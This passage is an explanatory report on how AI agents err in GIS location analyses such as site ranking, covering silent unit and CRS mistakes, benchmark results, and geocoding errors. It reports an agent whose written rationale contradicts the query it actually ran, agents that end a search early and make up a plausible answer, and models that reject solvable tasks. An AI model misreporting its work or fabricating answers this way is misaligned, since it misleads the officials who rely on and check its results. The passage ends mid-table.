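# Errors in AI-assisted location decisions and the human review that catches them

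## How software turns a question about place into a decision

A geographic information system (GIS) is software that stores, analyses and maps data tied to places. Governments and companies use it to prepare location decisions, which are decisions about where to act or how to treat a particular place, such as where to open a warehouse or which properties to insure. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency combines terrain, waterways and parcels in a GIS to draw flood hazard zones. A national insurance programme with $1.3 trillion of coverage relies on these maps, according to *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on tasks that working GIS analysts posted to a public forum.

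Trained analysts have usually done this work, using a map interface or writing scripts. A language model can now do much of it from a written request. In November 2026 Esri, which makes the ArcGIS software, was offering a trial version of a connection that lets outside AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude find places, plan routes and query spatial data. *What's new in geospatial AI (November 2026)* (Legacion and Wynn, 2026) gives the sample question "which 5 assets within 0.25 miles should I inspect next?" To answer it, the software has to make most of the location decision.

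### The parts of a spatial analysis

A GIS stores each kind of information about a territory in its own layer, so bus stops are in one layer and flood zones in another. Many layers are tables in which each row has a shape, such as a point for a bus stop, a line for a road, or a polygon for a parcel. A raster is a layer made of a grid of cells, each with a value. One elevation raster of New York City in GISAgentBench has 5,345 by 5,287 cells, each holding a height.

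Layers fit together only if the software has the right rules for reading their numbers. A coordinate reference system (CRS) is the set of rules, including the units, that ties a pair of numbers to a point on the Earth. Satellite navigation gives positions in degrees of latitude and longitude, while the Dutch national grid uses metres, so a church tower in Delft has a different pair of numbers in each. Reprojection is the conversion of coordinates from one CRS to another.

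Geocoding turns an address or place name into coordinates. Mari, a public chatbot that Maricopa County, Arizona, launched in June 2026, geocodes a resident's address whenever they ask for the nearest facility of some kind. It then calculates the distance from that point to every point in the relevant dataset and returns the closest ones, as Quinlan reports in *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (2026).

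Almost every site search uses two more operations. A buffer is the area within a fixed distance of a mapped feature. One GISAgentBench task is to draw a 400 m buffer around each New York census tract and calculate what percentage of that area parks cover. A spatial join links records by position. For example, the software can find which borough contains each address in the city and attach the borough's number to the address.

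### Agents, predictive models and image classifiers

An agent is a language model that runs software tools to complete a task. Given a request in ordinary language, it chooses data and operations, runs them, and uses each result to choose the next step. *Google Earth AI* (Efron and Barrington, 2025) reports that the charity GiveDirectly uses a Google agent and flood forecasts to identify communities at risk and send households cash to prepare. Both authors work for Google Research, so this is the supplier's own account.

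A predictive model uses patterns learned from past data to give each place a score or forecast. Bellwether, a project of Google's X laboratory, uses weather forecasts, population data, satellite images and property databases to predict building damage before a storm strikes. Its insurance clients use the predictions to pay claims faster.

An image classifier uses aerial or satellite pictures to identify what is at a place. Global Pulse, a UN innovation unit, uses Google's imagery models to assess damage after natural disasters. Efron and Barrington also describe the Bellwether and Global Pulse projects.

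The three are easy to confuse because an agent can call predictive models and image classifiers as tools. In Google's demonstration, a user asks an agent to find the people most vulnerable to an approaching hurricane. The agent first obtains the area where forecasters expect hurricane-force winds. It looks up which counties there have large populations, retrieves their official boundaries and intersects these with the wind zones. It then trains a small model on the spot to pick out the most vulnerable postal codes, and runs an object detector over satellite images of one of them to locate critical infrastructure. The user gets a single answer, so it would be hard to tell whether an error came from the forecast, the vulnerability scores or the image analysis.

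Agents also differ in how much they decide alone. *GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) grades GIS software from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, where the system learns from its successes and failures without supervision. At Level 1 the software repeats a workflow a person has laid out. At Level 2 it writes the workflow itself, for data a person supplies. At Level 3 it also selects the data, and at Level 4 it assesses its results and revises its work.

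### A clinic on one of 40 parcels

An imaginary city lies at latitude 52°, about as far north as Rotterdam. The latitude matters because a degree of longitude covers less ground farther from the equator. The city has 40 parcels where it could build a clinic, and an official asks an agent to rank them. A parcel must be outside the flood zone and within 400 m of a bus stop, and the clinic should serve the people who live farthest from the existing clinics. The work would run roughly as follows.

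1. The agent finds the data: parcel boundaries, the flood zone, bus stops, the addresses of existing clinics, and counts of residents by neighbourhood.
2. It geocodes the clinic addresses.
3. It reprojects every layer to one CRS in metres and repairs faulty shapes, such as a parcel whose outline crosses itself.
4. It removes the parcels that overlap the flood zone.
5. It draws a 400 m buffer around each bus stop and uses a spatial join to keep the parcels that a buffer reaches.
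6. It measures how far the residents of each neighbourhood live from their nearest existing clinic.
7. It scores each remaining parcel by the number of distant residents whom a clinic there would bring closer to care, and sorts the list.
8. It produces a map, a table and a short report.
9. The official reads the report, with or without a check by someone else, and signs the decision.

Every step uses the file an earlier step produced. If the agent geocodes one existing clinic to the wrong end of the city in step 2, the distances in step 6 and the order in step 7 are wrong, even though both of those steps run correctly.

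The request also leaves some details unspecified. The official did not say whether to measure the 400 m from the bus stop to the parcel's edge or to its centre, so a parcel whose near edge is 380 m away and whose centre is 420 m away could pass or fail. The official also did not say whether to measure in a straight line or along the street, or whether a parcel with one corner in the flood zone should be excluded. Pothuri and colleagues had GIS experts mark the practical pitfalls in their tasks in advance, and the experts found ambiguity about boundaries in 180 of the 349 tasks.

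Because this agent finds its own data, it would sit at Level 3 on Li and colleagues' scale. At that level, they still expect human analysts to make sure that the data, modelling, results and interpretation are reasonable.

### Silent errors

A missing file or a misspelt column name stops the analysis with an error message, and somebody fixes it. A silent error is a wrong result from an analysis that finished without any error message.

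*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple errors by agents that analyse ordinary tables. One agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired each entry on one list with all five on the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. In the other case, an agent joined two tables with an operation that keeps only matching rows, and the result lost a whole year of data. The same kind of join could drop a neighbourhood from the clinic analysis if the population table and the neighbourhood map write its code differently, and the residents left out may be the people the clinic is meant to serve.

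How often this happens depends on what one counts. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on data from the EU's statistical office and counted only the programs that ran and produced an answer. Even in the best of four set-ups, about one in five of those answers was wrong.

Some errors are specific to geographic analysis. In *GeoContra*, Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026) list scripts that are correct as code but draw buffers in degrees, drop places with a count of zero, or treat straight-line distance as travel distance. In their view, such a script changes the geographic question that the analysis answers. GISuser's trade article *Large Language Models in the GIS Workflow* (2026) explains that a common database function measures distance in the units of the layer's CRS, so a search for parcels within 500 m of a river can become a search within 500 degrees. In the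 clinic example, the same error would make the bus-stop limit 400 degrees. The city spans less than one degree, so all 40 parcels would pass the test. The script would finish normally, and the ranked list would look right.

Looking at the map does not always reveal an error. In one GISAgentBench task, an agent had to place a point inside each neighbourhood polygon of the San Francisco Bay area and record its coordinates in metres. The agent computed the points and then reprojected them, when it should have reprojected first. None of its 14 tool calls returned an error, and every point fell inside its neighbourhood, but the output failed every check for a match with the reference. The difference might be harmless if the points only position labels on a map, but it might matter if they are used to measure a distance that decides whether a parcel qualifies.

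An analysis can also be wrong about a place even when every computation is correct. Li and colleagues want GIS agents to verify their own work, but they explicitly limit this to whether the data operations are correct, not whether the results agree with ground truth, the independent evidence of what is at a place. If the bus company withdrew a stop last spring and the layer still contains it, the agent will draw an accurate buffer around a stop that no longer exists. This error is also silent, and rerunning the same steps on the same data will reproduce it.

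### A wrong analysis and a bad decision

Even if the agent makes no mistakes and correctly ranks a parcel first, the city can still choose badly. The owner may refuse to sell, or the health service may have no staff for that part of town. Bosman and Foley's 2024 article *AI Challenges Traditional Site Selection* lists what a company's choice of site involves beyond data: visits to the place, work with zoning authorities and neighbourhood groups, negotiation over things like electricity rates, and agreement among managers who want different things. Bosman and Foley are site-selection consultants with an interest in defending their profession, and the chatbots they discuss are long out of date. But their list describes what the decision requires, and better software does not shorten it much.

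Whether a mistake is an error in the analysis or a bad decision depends on the question the official meant to ask. If the official meant 400 m on foot and the agent measured in a straight line, the analysis is wrong. If the official asked for a straight line and a motorway runs between the bus stop and the parcel, the agent did what was asked, but the criterion was poor. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a business example of an analysis error, in which a model reports total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer. A clinic ranking could go wrong in the same way if it counted all the residents near a parcel when the official meant to count only those far from existing care.

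Li and colleagues make a similar distinction between cases where a person steps in. They call it interaction if the agent went wrong because it lacked context, and intervention if it had all the context it needed and still failed. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A colleague who knows GIS can find a buffer in the wrong units without knowing anything about health care, but someone has to think about the patients to see that 400 m is the wrong limit for those who use a walking frame.

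### The time to produce an answer and the time to check it

Agents make the first part of this work much faster. Geographers at Penn State built LLM-Find, which, according to the university, gathered aerial imagery and data on pavements, roads and school locations within minutes of a written request. The data were for a study of walking to school in Columbia, South Carolina. A companion agent then did the analysis, which Zhenlong Li, who led the study, compares to the work of a junior geographer. In GISAgentBench, the GIS operations for a typical task took 52 to 72 seconds, depending on the model, excluding the language models' response time.

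The checking in that same project was slow work. A program had already confirmed that every reference solution used real tools and valid arguments and ran to completion. Three GIS experts then traced the solutions by hand, step by step, and inspected the intermediate files and the finished maps. They found faults in solutions that had run without complaint and produced plausible output:

- slopes that the software had computed from elevation data still in degrees
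- shapes measured before the repair of invalid outlines instead of after it
- a calculation on a column that did not exist, which filled the reference answer with zeros or blanks

A benchmark needs exact answers, and few cities would do this much work for every request. But whoever checks the clinic list must answer similar questions, including which file of bus stops the agent used and what year it was from, which coordinate reference system (CRS) it used, and how many of the 40 parcels were left after each filter.

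An agent may make this harder. An analyst who builds a ranking by hand sees each intermediate map and can notice that the bus-stop step removed no parcels. A reviewer who receives the finished list has to reconstruct the choices behind it, and there may be more of them than necessary. The six models in GISAgentBench averaged between 13.6 and 28.5 tool calls per task, against 11.7 in the reference solutions. The agent's summary is a poor substitute for the record of what it ran. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes an agent that states in its written rationale that it left out trial accounts, although the query it ran includes them.

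Software can do some of the checking, such as testing units and row counts, and an organisation can reserve close review for the cases that matter most. But faster analysis also leads people to request more of it. An official who used to wait a week for one ranking can ask for ten in a morning, changing the bus-stop limit from 300 m to 500 m or using a different population file, and each version has its own steps to trace.

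## Errors in analyses planned by language-model agents

An agent ranks the clinic parcels using the official's request, the files it can find and the messages its tools return. An error can occur without showing up in any of them.

Requests for an analysis leave some choices to the agent. In *GeoBenchX*, Krechetova and Kochedykov (2025) tested seven language models on requests for maps and figures, including one to compare freshwater withdrawal between African countries with and without significant railway networks. They accept four responses to this request: separate maps of railways and water use, one map that combines them, a statistical comparison that uses a threshold for "significant", or a refusal because the request is too vague. An agent that sets its own threshold can produce a tidy result, and the user may never learn that there was a threshold.

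Each step also carries forward any error in the file it receives, and the tool's message shows only whether the tool ran. A buffer tool, for example, runs normally on the wrong layer. In one GISAgentBench task, an agent had to clip New York's shoreline to the borough boundaries and deliver the lines in their original CRS. Its first attempt failed with an error message about invalid shapes, so it repaired them and clipped again. After 34 tool calls, it delivered lines that failed the check because it had not kept the original CRS, a mistake that no tool message had flagged. Only one of the six models that Pothuri and colleagues tested kept the original CRS on this task.

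Error messages do help agents with the faults they cover. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 53 tasks and 117 tools. Some agents could react to each message, while others wrote a complete plan first and followed it whatever the messages said. A language model that can read images compared the finished maps with reference maps and scored them out of 100. The best agent that reacted at every step scored 78, and no agent with a fixed plan reached 4. Agents still struggled with settings such as distances and CRS codes. Even the best of the reacting agents matched the reference tool and its settings in only 54% of steps. Most of the models tested are now old.

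### A test on 349 practitioners' tasks

Early tests of GIS agents mostly measured how closely their plans or code resembled an expert's. In *GeoAnalystBench*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 50 tasks from tutorials and academic papers. They judged 95% of ChatGPT-4o-mini's workflows valid, but its code scored only 0.39 out of 1 for similarity to the experts' code. Neither number measures whether the resulting map would have been right. Choosing the best site was among the hardest kinds of task for every model.

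GISAgentBench, which Pothuri and colleagues released in August 2026, compares the output file with an exact reference. They collected about 110,000 threads from the forum GIS Stack Exchange. Keyword rules and two rounds of screening by a language model reduced these to about 2,000 candidates, and further checks left 349 tasks. Because a model might have seen the published answers in training, they adapted each problem to new data from one of six areas, five in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Claude Fable 5, which they excluded from the test, wrote the reference solutions, and GIS experts reviewed them.

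For each task, the agent receives a written request, the data files, and a description of the required output file, including its columns and coordinate reference system. The agent can use 128 GIS tools and make up to 50 tool calls. An output passes only if its structure is right and every value agrees with the reference to within about 0.01%. A separate closeness score, from 0 to 1, gives partial credit for similar shapes and values, and a missing file scores 0.

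| Model | Tasks solved | Closeness | Tool calls that returned an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 0.663 | 2.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 29.5% | 0.606 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 0.595 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.538 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 0.436 | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 0.380 | 9.5% |

The best model solved 114 of the 349 tasks. It averaged 25.5 tool calls per task with an error rate of 2.9%, which works out to fewer than one error message per task. Someone watching only for error messages would have seen little difference between this model and one that solved every task.

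Closeness was two to three times the success rate for every model, so a typical failed output still contained much of the right answer. Shapes were usually good, and where a row in the output matched a row in the reference, the numbers were usually close. But the outputs were missing an average of 11% to 17% of the reference rows, depending on the model. In the clinic analysis, a similar error would leave out four to seven of the 40 parcels. A reader could check every parcel in the ranking and still not notice that others were missing.

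Overlay and suitability tasks, the family that includes site searches like the clinic's, were among the easiest. The best model solved 38% of them.

### How the failed analyses went wrong

Pothuri and colleagues sorted 1,381 failed runs by type of fault. A run can have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A required operation was missing | 28.3% |
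| Operations ran in the wrong order | 18.4% |
| The agent repeated or undid steps without getting further | 14.4% |
| All operations present and in a valid order, cause unexplained | 14.1% |
| Every model failed the task in the same way | 13.8% |
| The agent used the wrong tool | 13.4% |
| The agent never wrote the required file | 9.9% |
| A setting or formula was wrong | 7.8% |
| The agent did not recover from a tool failure | 3.4% |
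| The agent broke the rules for record identifiers | 2.8% |
| Reprojection was missing or incomplete | 2.8% |
| The agent delivered the output too early or unsorted | 1.9% |
| The notes did not identify a fault | 16.8% |

Agents can omit even very simple operations. One task was to convert a Dutch land-cover raster to polygons in the national grid, which uses metres. Claude 4.6 Opus made one tool call, which produced polygons in degrees, and submitted them without reprojecting them. All six models failed this task, each with at most one tool error, even though the experts had marked no special pitfall in it.

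The most common ordering mistake was calculating slope from an elevation raster before resizing its cells, instead of after. The operations work in either order, but the resulting slopes differ.

When agents used the wrong tool, they had often chosen one whose name sounded right. In a task on hospitals around San Francisco Bay, the agent had to draw a 1 km circle around each hospital and keep only the part that was nearer to that hospital than to any other. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced several of the reference steps with one tool that clips circles to polygons. It finished in nine calls without an error, but its output scored 0 for closeness. A more typical mistake was to use a plain spatial join where the task needed one that also counts or sums the matches. In the clinic analysis, a plain join could list a parcel several times, once for each bus stop within 400 m.

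Wrong settings account for only 7.8% of these failures, which seems hard to reconcile with the weak results for settings in the test by Yu and colleagues. The method of diagnosis may explain some of the difference. In the unexplained group, the sequence of tool names showed no fault. But a buffer of 400 feet and a buffer of 400 metres look identical in a list of tool names, so wrong settings may well have caused some of the unexplained failures.

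Any review limited to the list of operations has the same problem. Pothuri and colleagues found that the agents performed 68% to 83% of the kinds of operation that the reference solutions needed, but solved 12% to 33% of the tasks.

Success also varied with the pitfalls that the experts had marked. Across all six models, the rates were:

- 15.2% on tasks with geometry and topology errors, such as outlines that cross themselves or polygons that overlap when they should only touch
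- 22.0% on tasks where layers had different coordinate reference systems, a mismatch that can spoil every later distance
- 24.1% on rasters with "NoData" cells, which hold a code for a missing measurement that software can mistake for a real value
- about 27% on tasks with unclear boundaries or mismatched units

The average over all tasks was 23.8%, so faulty geometry made a large difference. Tasks with CRS pitfalls did less than two percentage points worse than the average, although Pothuri and colleagues also call CRS mismatches especially damaging. These tasks made up 244 of the 349, so their result could hardly have differed much from the overall average.

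### How far to trust the 32.7% figure

The pass mark allowed an error of only 0.01%, which is 4 cm on a distance of 400 m. A clinic ranking with every distance wrong by a metre would fail, although the order of the parcels would probably be the same. Terrain tasks had the second-lowest success rate of the five families but the highest closeness, because long calculations often gave results just outside the tolerance. More than 32.7% of the outputs would therefore have been good enough for some uses.

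The closeness score, by contrast, can make an output look better than it is. It compares values only in the rows that the scoring program could match, and when other matching methods fail, the program picks the most favourable pairing. An output can also be close on average but wrong about the parcel that the city buys. A closeness score of 0.663 does not mean that two thirds of the outputs were fit to use.

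If the tasks are a random sample of such work, the margin of error on 32.7% is about five percentage points either way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over Claude 4.6 Opus could be due to chance. Each model also attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much performance varies between runs. In *GISclaw*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks three times on each of six models, and the results for the same task varied appreciably even with the strongest models.

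No model solved some of the tasks, and the tasks themselves may be at fault. The label for such tasks applies to 190 failed runs, or about 32 tasks if all six runs of each task carry it. Removing those tasks would raise the best score only to about 36%.

Han and colleagues also report that their GISclaw agent, with its best set-up, completed an average of 97% of the GeoAnalystBench tasks. The apparent contradiction with the GISAgentBench score could be due to a better agent, easier tasks or softer marking. Because the two scores come from different tests of success, they don't show how much each factor contributes. GeoAnalystBench tasks average 5.8 steps, about half the length of GISAgentBench tasks. The GISclaw agent also writes its own Python code instead of using a fixed set of tools, and its instructions require it to print the column names, CRS and sample rows of each file before it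 starts the analysis.

Stronger models have appeared since Pothuri and colleagues ran theirs in July 2026, but as of early December 2026 there seem to be no published GISAgentBench scores for them. They would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the remaining difficulty. It tested nine models on shorter questions about distances, directions and shapes in 201 countries and territories. Even when the agents received all the correct facts and could run code, the best answered 65.3% correctly. Better data would not have fixed the remaining errors, which were in the computation. With the correct facts supplied, every model also did worse on places in low-income countries.

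### Errors across a chain of steps

A simple calculation shows how a low success rate can come from steps that are each fairly reliable. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that the result is right only if all *n* steps are right. The chance of a right result is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. The reference solutions average 11.7 steps, so a success rate of 32.7% gives:

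*p*^11.7 = 0.327, and therefore *p* ≈ 0.91

On these assumptions, an agent that gets about nine in ten steps right would get two in three analyses wrong. It would get the nine-step clinic ranking right a little over 40% of the time. To get 95% of 11.7-step analyses right, it would need to get about 99.6% of steps right.

The 91% is not a measurement, because real steps are not independent, as the models' results show. If each model's successes fell on tasks at random, all six would solve the same task about once in 7,500 tasks, but at least three of the 349 tasks were solved by all six. Much of the outcome depends on the task, and the same tasks tend to be easy for different models. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

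The formula is only an illustration for other reasons too. One misunderstanding, such as reading feet as metres, can cause errors in several steps at once. Agents also repair some of their errors, as with the invalid shapes in the shoreline task. Some mistakes do not affect the result. In a task on the boundary of Harris County, Texas, Claude 4.6 Opus left out the step that repairs faulty outlines and still matched the reference exactly, because the outline had no faults. The formula also does not cover omitted steps, which have no success rate because they never ran.

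A good result at every step does not guarantee a good result overall. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) gave three models spatial puzzles, such as dividing a square into a required set of shapes with two straight lines. Two of the models failed most often by giving answers whose local logic was correct but which broke a condition on the whole. In one answer, both lines were valid but produced a quadrilateral where the puzzle required a pentagon. The puzzles were not GIS tasks, but a comparable GIS error would be a set of clinic catchments that are each well drawn but leave out one neighbourhood.

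### Requests that the available data cannot answer

Sometimes the right answer is that the analysis is impossible with the data at hand. Krechetova and Kochedykov designed 98 of their 202 tasks so that the agent could not solve them with its data and tools. The agent could call a special tool to reject a task, and its instructions explained when to do so.

Models that were better at rejecting impossible tasks were generally worse at completing solvable ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled only 14% of the impossible tasks correctly but solved 50% of the solvable ones. Its attempts at the impossible tasks averaged about seven tool calls, when a single rejection would have been enough. The model o3-mini handled 76% of the impossible tasks correctly, but it also rejected many tasks it could have solved and succeeded on only 21% of the solvable ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, with 59% on the impossible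 tasks and 44% on the solvable ones.

These results date from early 2025, and the models are long out of date. Language models also did the scoring, although the best of the three judges agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 44 tasks. Krechetova and Kochedykov made the tasks harder by telling the agents not to ask the user for clarification, which a city could allow. But the trade-off is likely to persist in some form, because telling an agent to decline more readily will also stop some sound analyses.

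An agent can also stop searching too soon, even when it has access to the right data. In *EVGeoQA*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents search three Chinese cities for an electric-car charger near somewhere the driver wanted to go, such as a café. The search tool covered a radius of 5 km, so the agent had to move its search point to find anything farther away. In Hangzhou, the agents' first two suggestions included an acceptable charger in 53% of cases where the best one was less than 10 km away, but in only 35% of cases when there was no distance limit. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to agents that ended the search early and made up a plausible answer from the little they had found.

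They also report that models did consistently better with a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, but their figures are more mixed. With this mode on, the small model Qwen3-8B moved its search point about twice as often in the city of Linyi, and its score rose from 29% to 44%. In Qingdao, turning the mode on lowered its score from 28% to 24%.

An incomplete search would be especially damaging in the clinic analysis. If the city has eleven clinics and the agent finds only eight, residents near the other three appear to have no care nearby. A parcel next door to an existing clinic could then rank highest and be described in the report as the place of greatest need.

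### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

If an official asks the agent how sure it is, its answer comes from the same process as the rest of its text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), training shows a model how people sound when they are sure, but not how often such people are correct. This is a position paper arguing for a rival kind of model, but measurements on geographic and local questions give the paper some support.

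The usual measure is calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of right answers in each group. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.30. The calibration error is the average gap across groups.

*Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) measured the error of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on general-knowledge questions in English, the same questions in Marathi (an Indian language), and region-specific questions. Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4, whose error went from 0.195 to 0.205, but its error on the region-specific questions was 0.421. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rose from 0.071 in English to 0.122 in Marathi and 0.378 on the region-specific questions.

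A model that is always too confident could still be useful if it were less confident when it was wrong, because a reviewer could check the least confident answers first. *Beyond Calibration* also tested this, using a score that equals 0.5 when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly. On the local questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.521 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.558, so sorting their answers by confidence would have been almost useless.

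Models' confidence also becomes less reliable as the question gets more precise. *TimeSpot* (2026) tested how well models can tell where someone took a photograph. The calibration error of Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.021 for the continent and 0.054 for the country, and the other three models also had larger errors for the country. All four were overconfident. These errors are much smaller than those on the local questions in *Beyond Calibration*, so the type of question matters too. But a location decision usually needs an answer at the scale of a parcel or a street.

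Both studies used questions with a single answer. No published study seems to have measured stated confidence for complete GIS analyses, in which the agent would have to judge its choice of data, its plan and every setting together. An organisation can correct a model's confidence by comparing it with results that people have already checked. For the clinic ranking, it would need a collection of similar analyses with known right answers, preferably from the same city, because errors were much larger on local questions than on general ones.

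## Wrong coordinates, distances and addresses

The clinic analysis stores each position as a pair of coordinates. Software that misinterprets a correct pair will put the position in the wrong place, and a geocoder can supply the wrong coordinates. Either error can lead an agent to rank the parcels by wrong distances, even if it plans every step well.

### Coordinates read by the wrong rules

People usually give latitude first, but several file formats, including GeoJSON, store longitude first. Suppose the imaginary city lies at 52° north and 4.5° east. A script that reads the pairs in the wrong order moves the bus stops to 4.5° north and 52° east, in the Indian Ocean off Somalia. The list of parcels within 400 m of a stop is then empty, and someone will probably ask why. A swap that affects only one existing clinic is harder to notice, because the list has its usual length even though the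 neighbourhoods around that clinic appear to have no care nearby.

Software can reject a swapped latitude and longitude outright only if the result is impossible. Latitude never exceeds 90°, so swapping the coordinates of Los Angeles, at 118° west, gives an impossible latitude. Swapping those of New York, at 74° west, gives a point in Antarctica, and swapping those of any place in Europe or Africa gives another valid position. Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026), in *MESSY STREETS*, built a test of geocoders from addresses on web pages and first had to filter out impossible coordinates. The filter removed 376,614 of about 20 million distinct records, or nearly 2%. It would have missed swapped pairs that stayed within the valid range.

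A file can also lack any record of its CRS, and then somebody has to supply one. GIS software has two commands that are easy to confuse. One attaches a CRS label without changing the coordinates, and the other, reprojection, recalculates them. In the Dutch national grid, the centre of Delft is at roughly 84,500 m east and 447,500 m north. If an agent labels those coordinates as UTM zone 31, another grid in metres that covers the western Netherlands, Delft appears in the sea south of Ghana, because northward distances in that grid start at the equator.

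Errors of thousands of kilometres are obvious on a map, but datum errors are much smaller and easier to miss. The datum is the part of a CRS that fixes the assumed shape of the Earth and ties it to the ground, so the same latitude and longitude mark different points under different datums. Near Rotterdam, a position in European Datum 1950, which is common on older maps, is about 130 m from the position with the same coordinates in WGS 84, the datum of satellite navigation. Distances between layers are still right if every layer uses the old datum, but they can be wrong if only one does and the software skips the conversion. A bus stop 300 m from a parcel could then appear anywhere from 170 m to 430 m away, depending on the direction of the shift.

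### Buffers in degrees

With a 400-degree buffer, as in the earlier example, every parcel passes the filter. In *I Let an AI Write My GIS Workflow. Here's What Broke*, the practitioner danmaps reports the same mistake in code that an AI system wrote for Esri's ArcGIS Pro, but doesn't say how many times it occurred.

A partly correct fix is harder to detect. A degree of latitude is about 111 km long, so a script can convert 400 m to 0.0036° and draw the buffer with that radius. The distance is correct to the north and south, but at 52° latitude a degree of longitude is only about 68.5 km long, so the buffer reaches 246 m to the east and west. On the ground it is an ellipse with 62% of the intended area, and a parcel 300 m east of the bus stop wrongly fails the 400 m test, while one 300 m north passes.

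### Buffers in Web Mercator

Most web maps use the Web Mercator projection. Its coordinates are nominally in metres, but one unit equals one metre on the ground only at the equator. Checking that the units are metres will not reveal this problem.

The stretching follows from how the projection flattens the globe. At latitude φ, the circle around the Earth has a length of 2πR cos φ, where R is the Earth's radius. Web Mercator draws all these circles equally wide, at 2πR, and so stretches east–west lengths by 1/cos φ. It stretches north–south lengths by the same factor to keep small shapes recognisable. To get back to the ground, one multiplies by cos φ:

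400 × cos 52° = 400 × 0.616 ≈ 246 m

Area shrinks by the square of the same factor (0.616² ≈ 0.38), so the buffer covers about 38% of the intended area. The results for six of the 40 parcels might be as follows.

| Parcel | Ground distance to nearest stop | Distance in Web Mercator units | Result of a 400-unit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 m | 195 | Stays, correctly |
| B | 240 m | 390 | Stays, correctly |
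| C | 260 m | 422 | Drops out, wrongly |
| D | 330 m | 536 | Drops out, wrongly |
| E | 390 m | 633 | Drops out, wrongly |
| F | 450 m | 731 | Drops out, correctly |

The list would omit every parcel between 246 m and 400 m from its nearest stop. Around an isolated stop with evenly spread parcels, that is 62% of the parcels that should qualify. The share is smaller where stops are close enough for their full-size buffers to overlap. Every parcel on the list does meet the rule, so an official who measures distances only for listed parcels will find nothing wrong.

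The error has the opposite effect when the requirement is a minimum distance. If the clinic had to be at least 400 m from a fuel depot, the same script would accept a parcel 250 m away.

The size of the error depends on the city. A 400-unit buffer covers almost exactly 400 m in Singapore, about 347 m in Houston and about 200 m in Helsinki, so a script can pass every test in Singapore and fail badly in Helsinki. The stretching is nearly uniform within one city, so ranking clinics by distance still works, but any rule that uses a fixed number of metres is unreliable.

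### How a geocoder places an address

A geocoder compares the text of an address with the records in a reference database and returns the coordinates of the best match. Many geocoders give each candidate a match score. *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (2022), a study of distances to polling places, used the ArcGIS geocoder with its default minimum score of 80, which tolerates some spelling mistakes. The score measures how similar the two pieces of text are, so an address can match a record perfectly and still be put in the wrong place if the record's coordinates are wrong.

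The position's precision depends on what the database holds. If the database has a point for the building, the geocoder can return that point as an exact match, with an error that may be only a few metres.

If the database has only the street and its range of house numbers, the geocoder can interpolate. Suppose the odd numbers from 1 to 99 run along 500 m of street. The geocoder puts number 25 at (25 − 1)/(99 − 1) of the way along, or about 122 m from the start. This assumes all plots are equally wide. If a school occupies the first 200 m, number 25 might be 250 m along, an error of almost 130 m.

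If a geocoder cannot find the street either, it may fall back to the centre of the postcode or town. It still returns a pair of coordinates, often with many decimal places. If it put a clinic at the centre of a large postcode, people living near that point would appear to have care close by, and those beside the real clinic would appear to lack it.

Some geocoders label each result with the kind of match. Google's labels are "rooftop", "range interpolated", "geometric center" and "approximate". An agent that keeps only the coordinates loses this information. Padilla (2026) tested three geocoders in Puerto Rico for *Wrong yet Confident* and had to rerun all the Google queries because the first script had not saved the label.

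### The Kansas farm

A default location did lasting harm to a family in Kansas. MaxMind, a company that estimates the location of internet addresses, could identify only the country for many US addresses. It assigned them a point near the centre of the country and, according to the privacy association IAPP, rounded the coordinates for convenience. The rounded point, 38° north and 97° west, was on a farm near the town of Potwin.

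James and Theresa Arnold, who rented the farmhouse, sued MaxMind in August 2016 over the internet addresses associated with their home, which Insurance Journal (2016) reported numbered more than 600 million. They alleged that the default had been in use for 14 years and that police had come at all hours looking for runaway children, stolen cars and pornographers, according to a summary of their complaint in Courthouse News' *Reporter Rescues Couple From Digital Hell*.

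A pair of coordinates cannot express "somewhere in the United States", so a police officer who looked up such an address in the database saw a particular house. MaxMind later moved the default to the middle of a lake, which protects residents but still gives a precise point for an unknown place. Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm* also notes that customers seldom update their copies of the data, so the old position could stay in use for years. The family's lawyer said that a sheriff's officer had visited about a month before that report, well after the company learned of the error.

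### Match rates and positional errors

Organisations often judge a geocoding run by its match rate, the share of addresses for which the geocoder returned a position. Gaere and von Wangenheim measured how misleading this rate can be. They gave 12 geocoders the same 1,000 addresses, copied exactly from web pages, errors and oddities included. They counted an answer as right if it fell in the same grid cell, roughly 1.2 km by 0.6 km, as the reference position. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

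| Geocoder | Returned a position | In the right cell | Returned a position in another cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 100.0% | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| ArcGIS | 99.8% | 85.3% | 14.5% |
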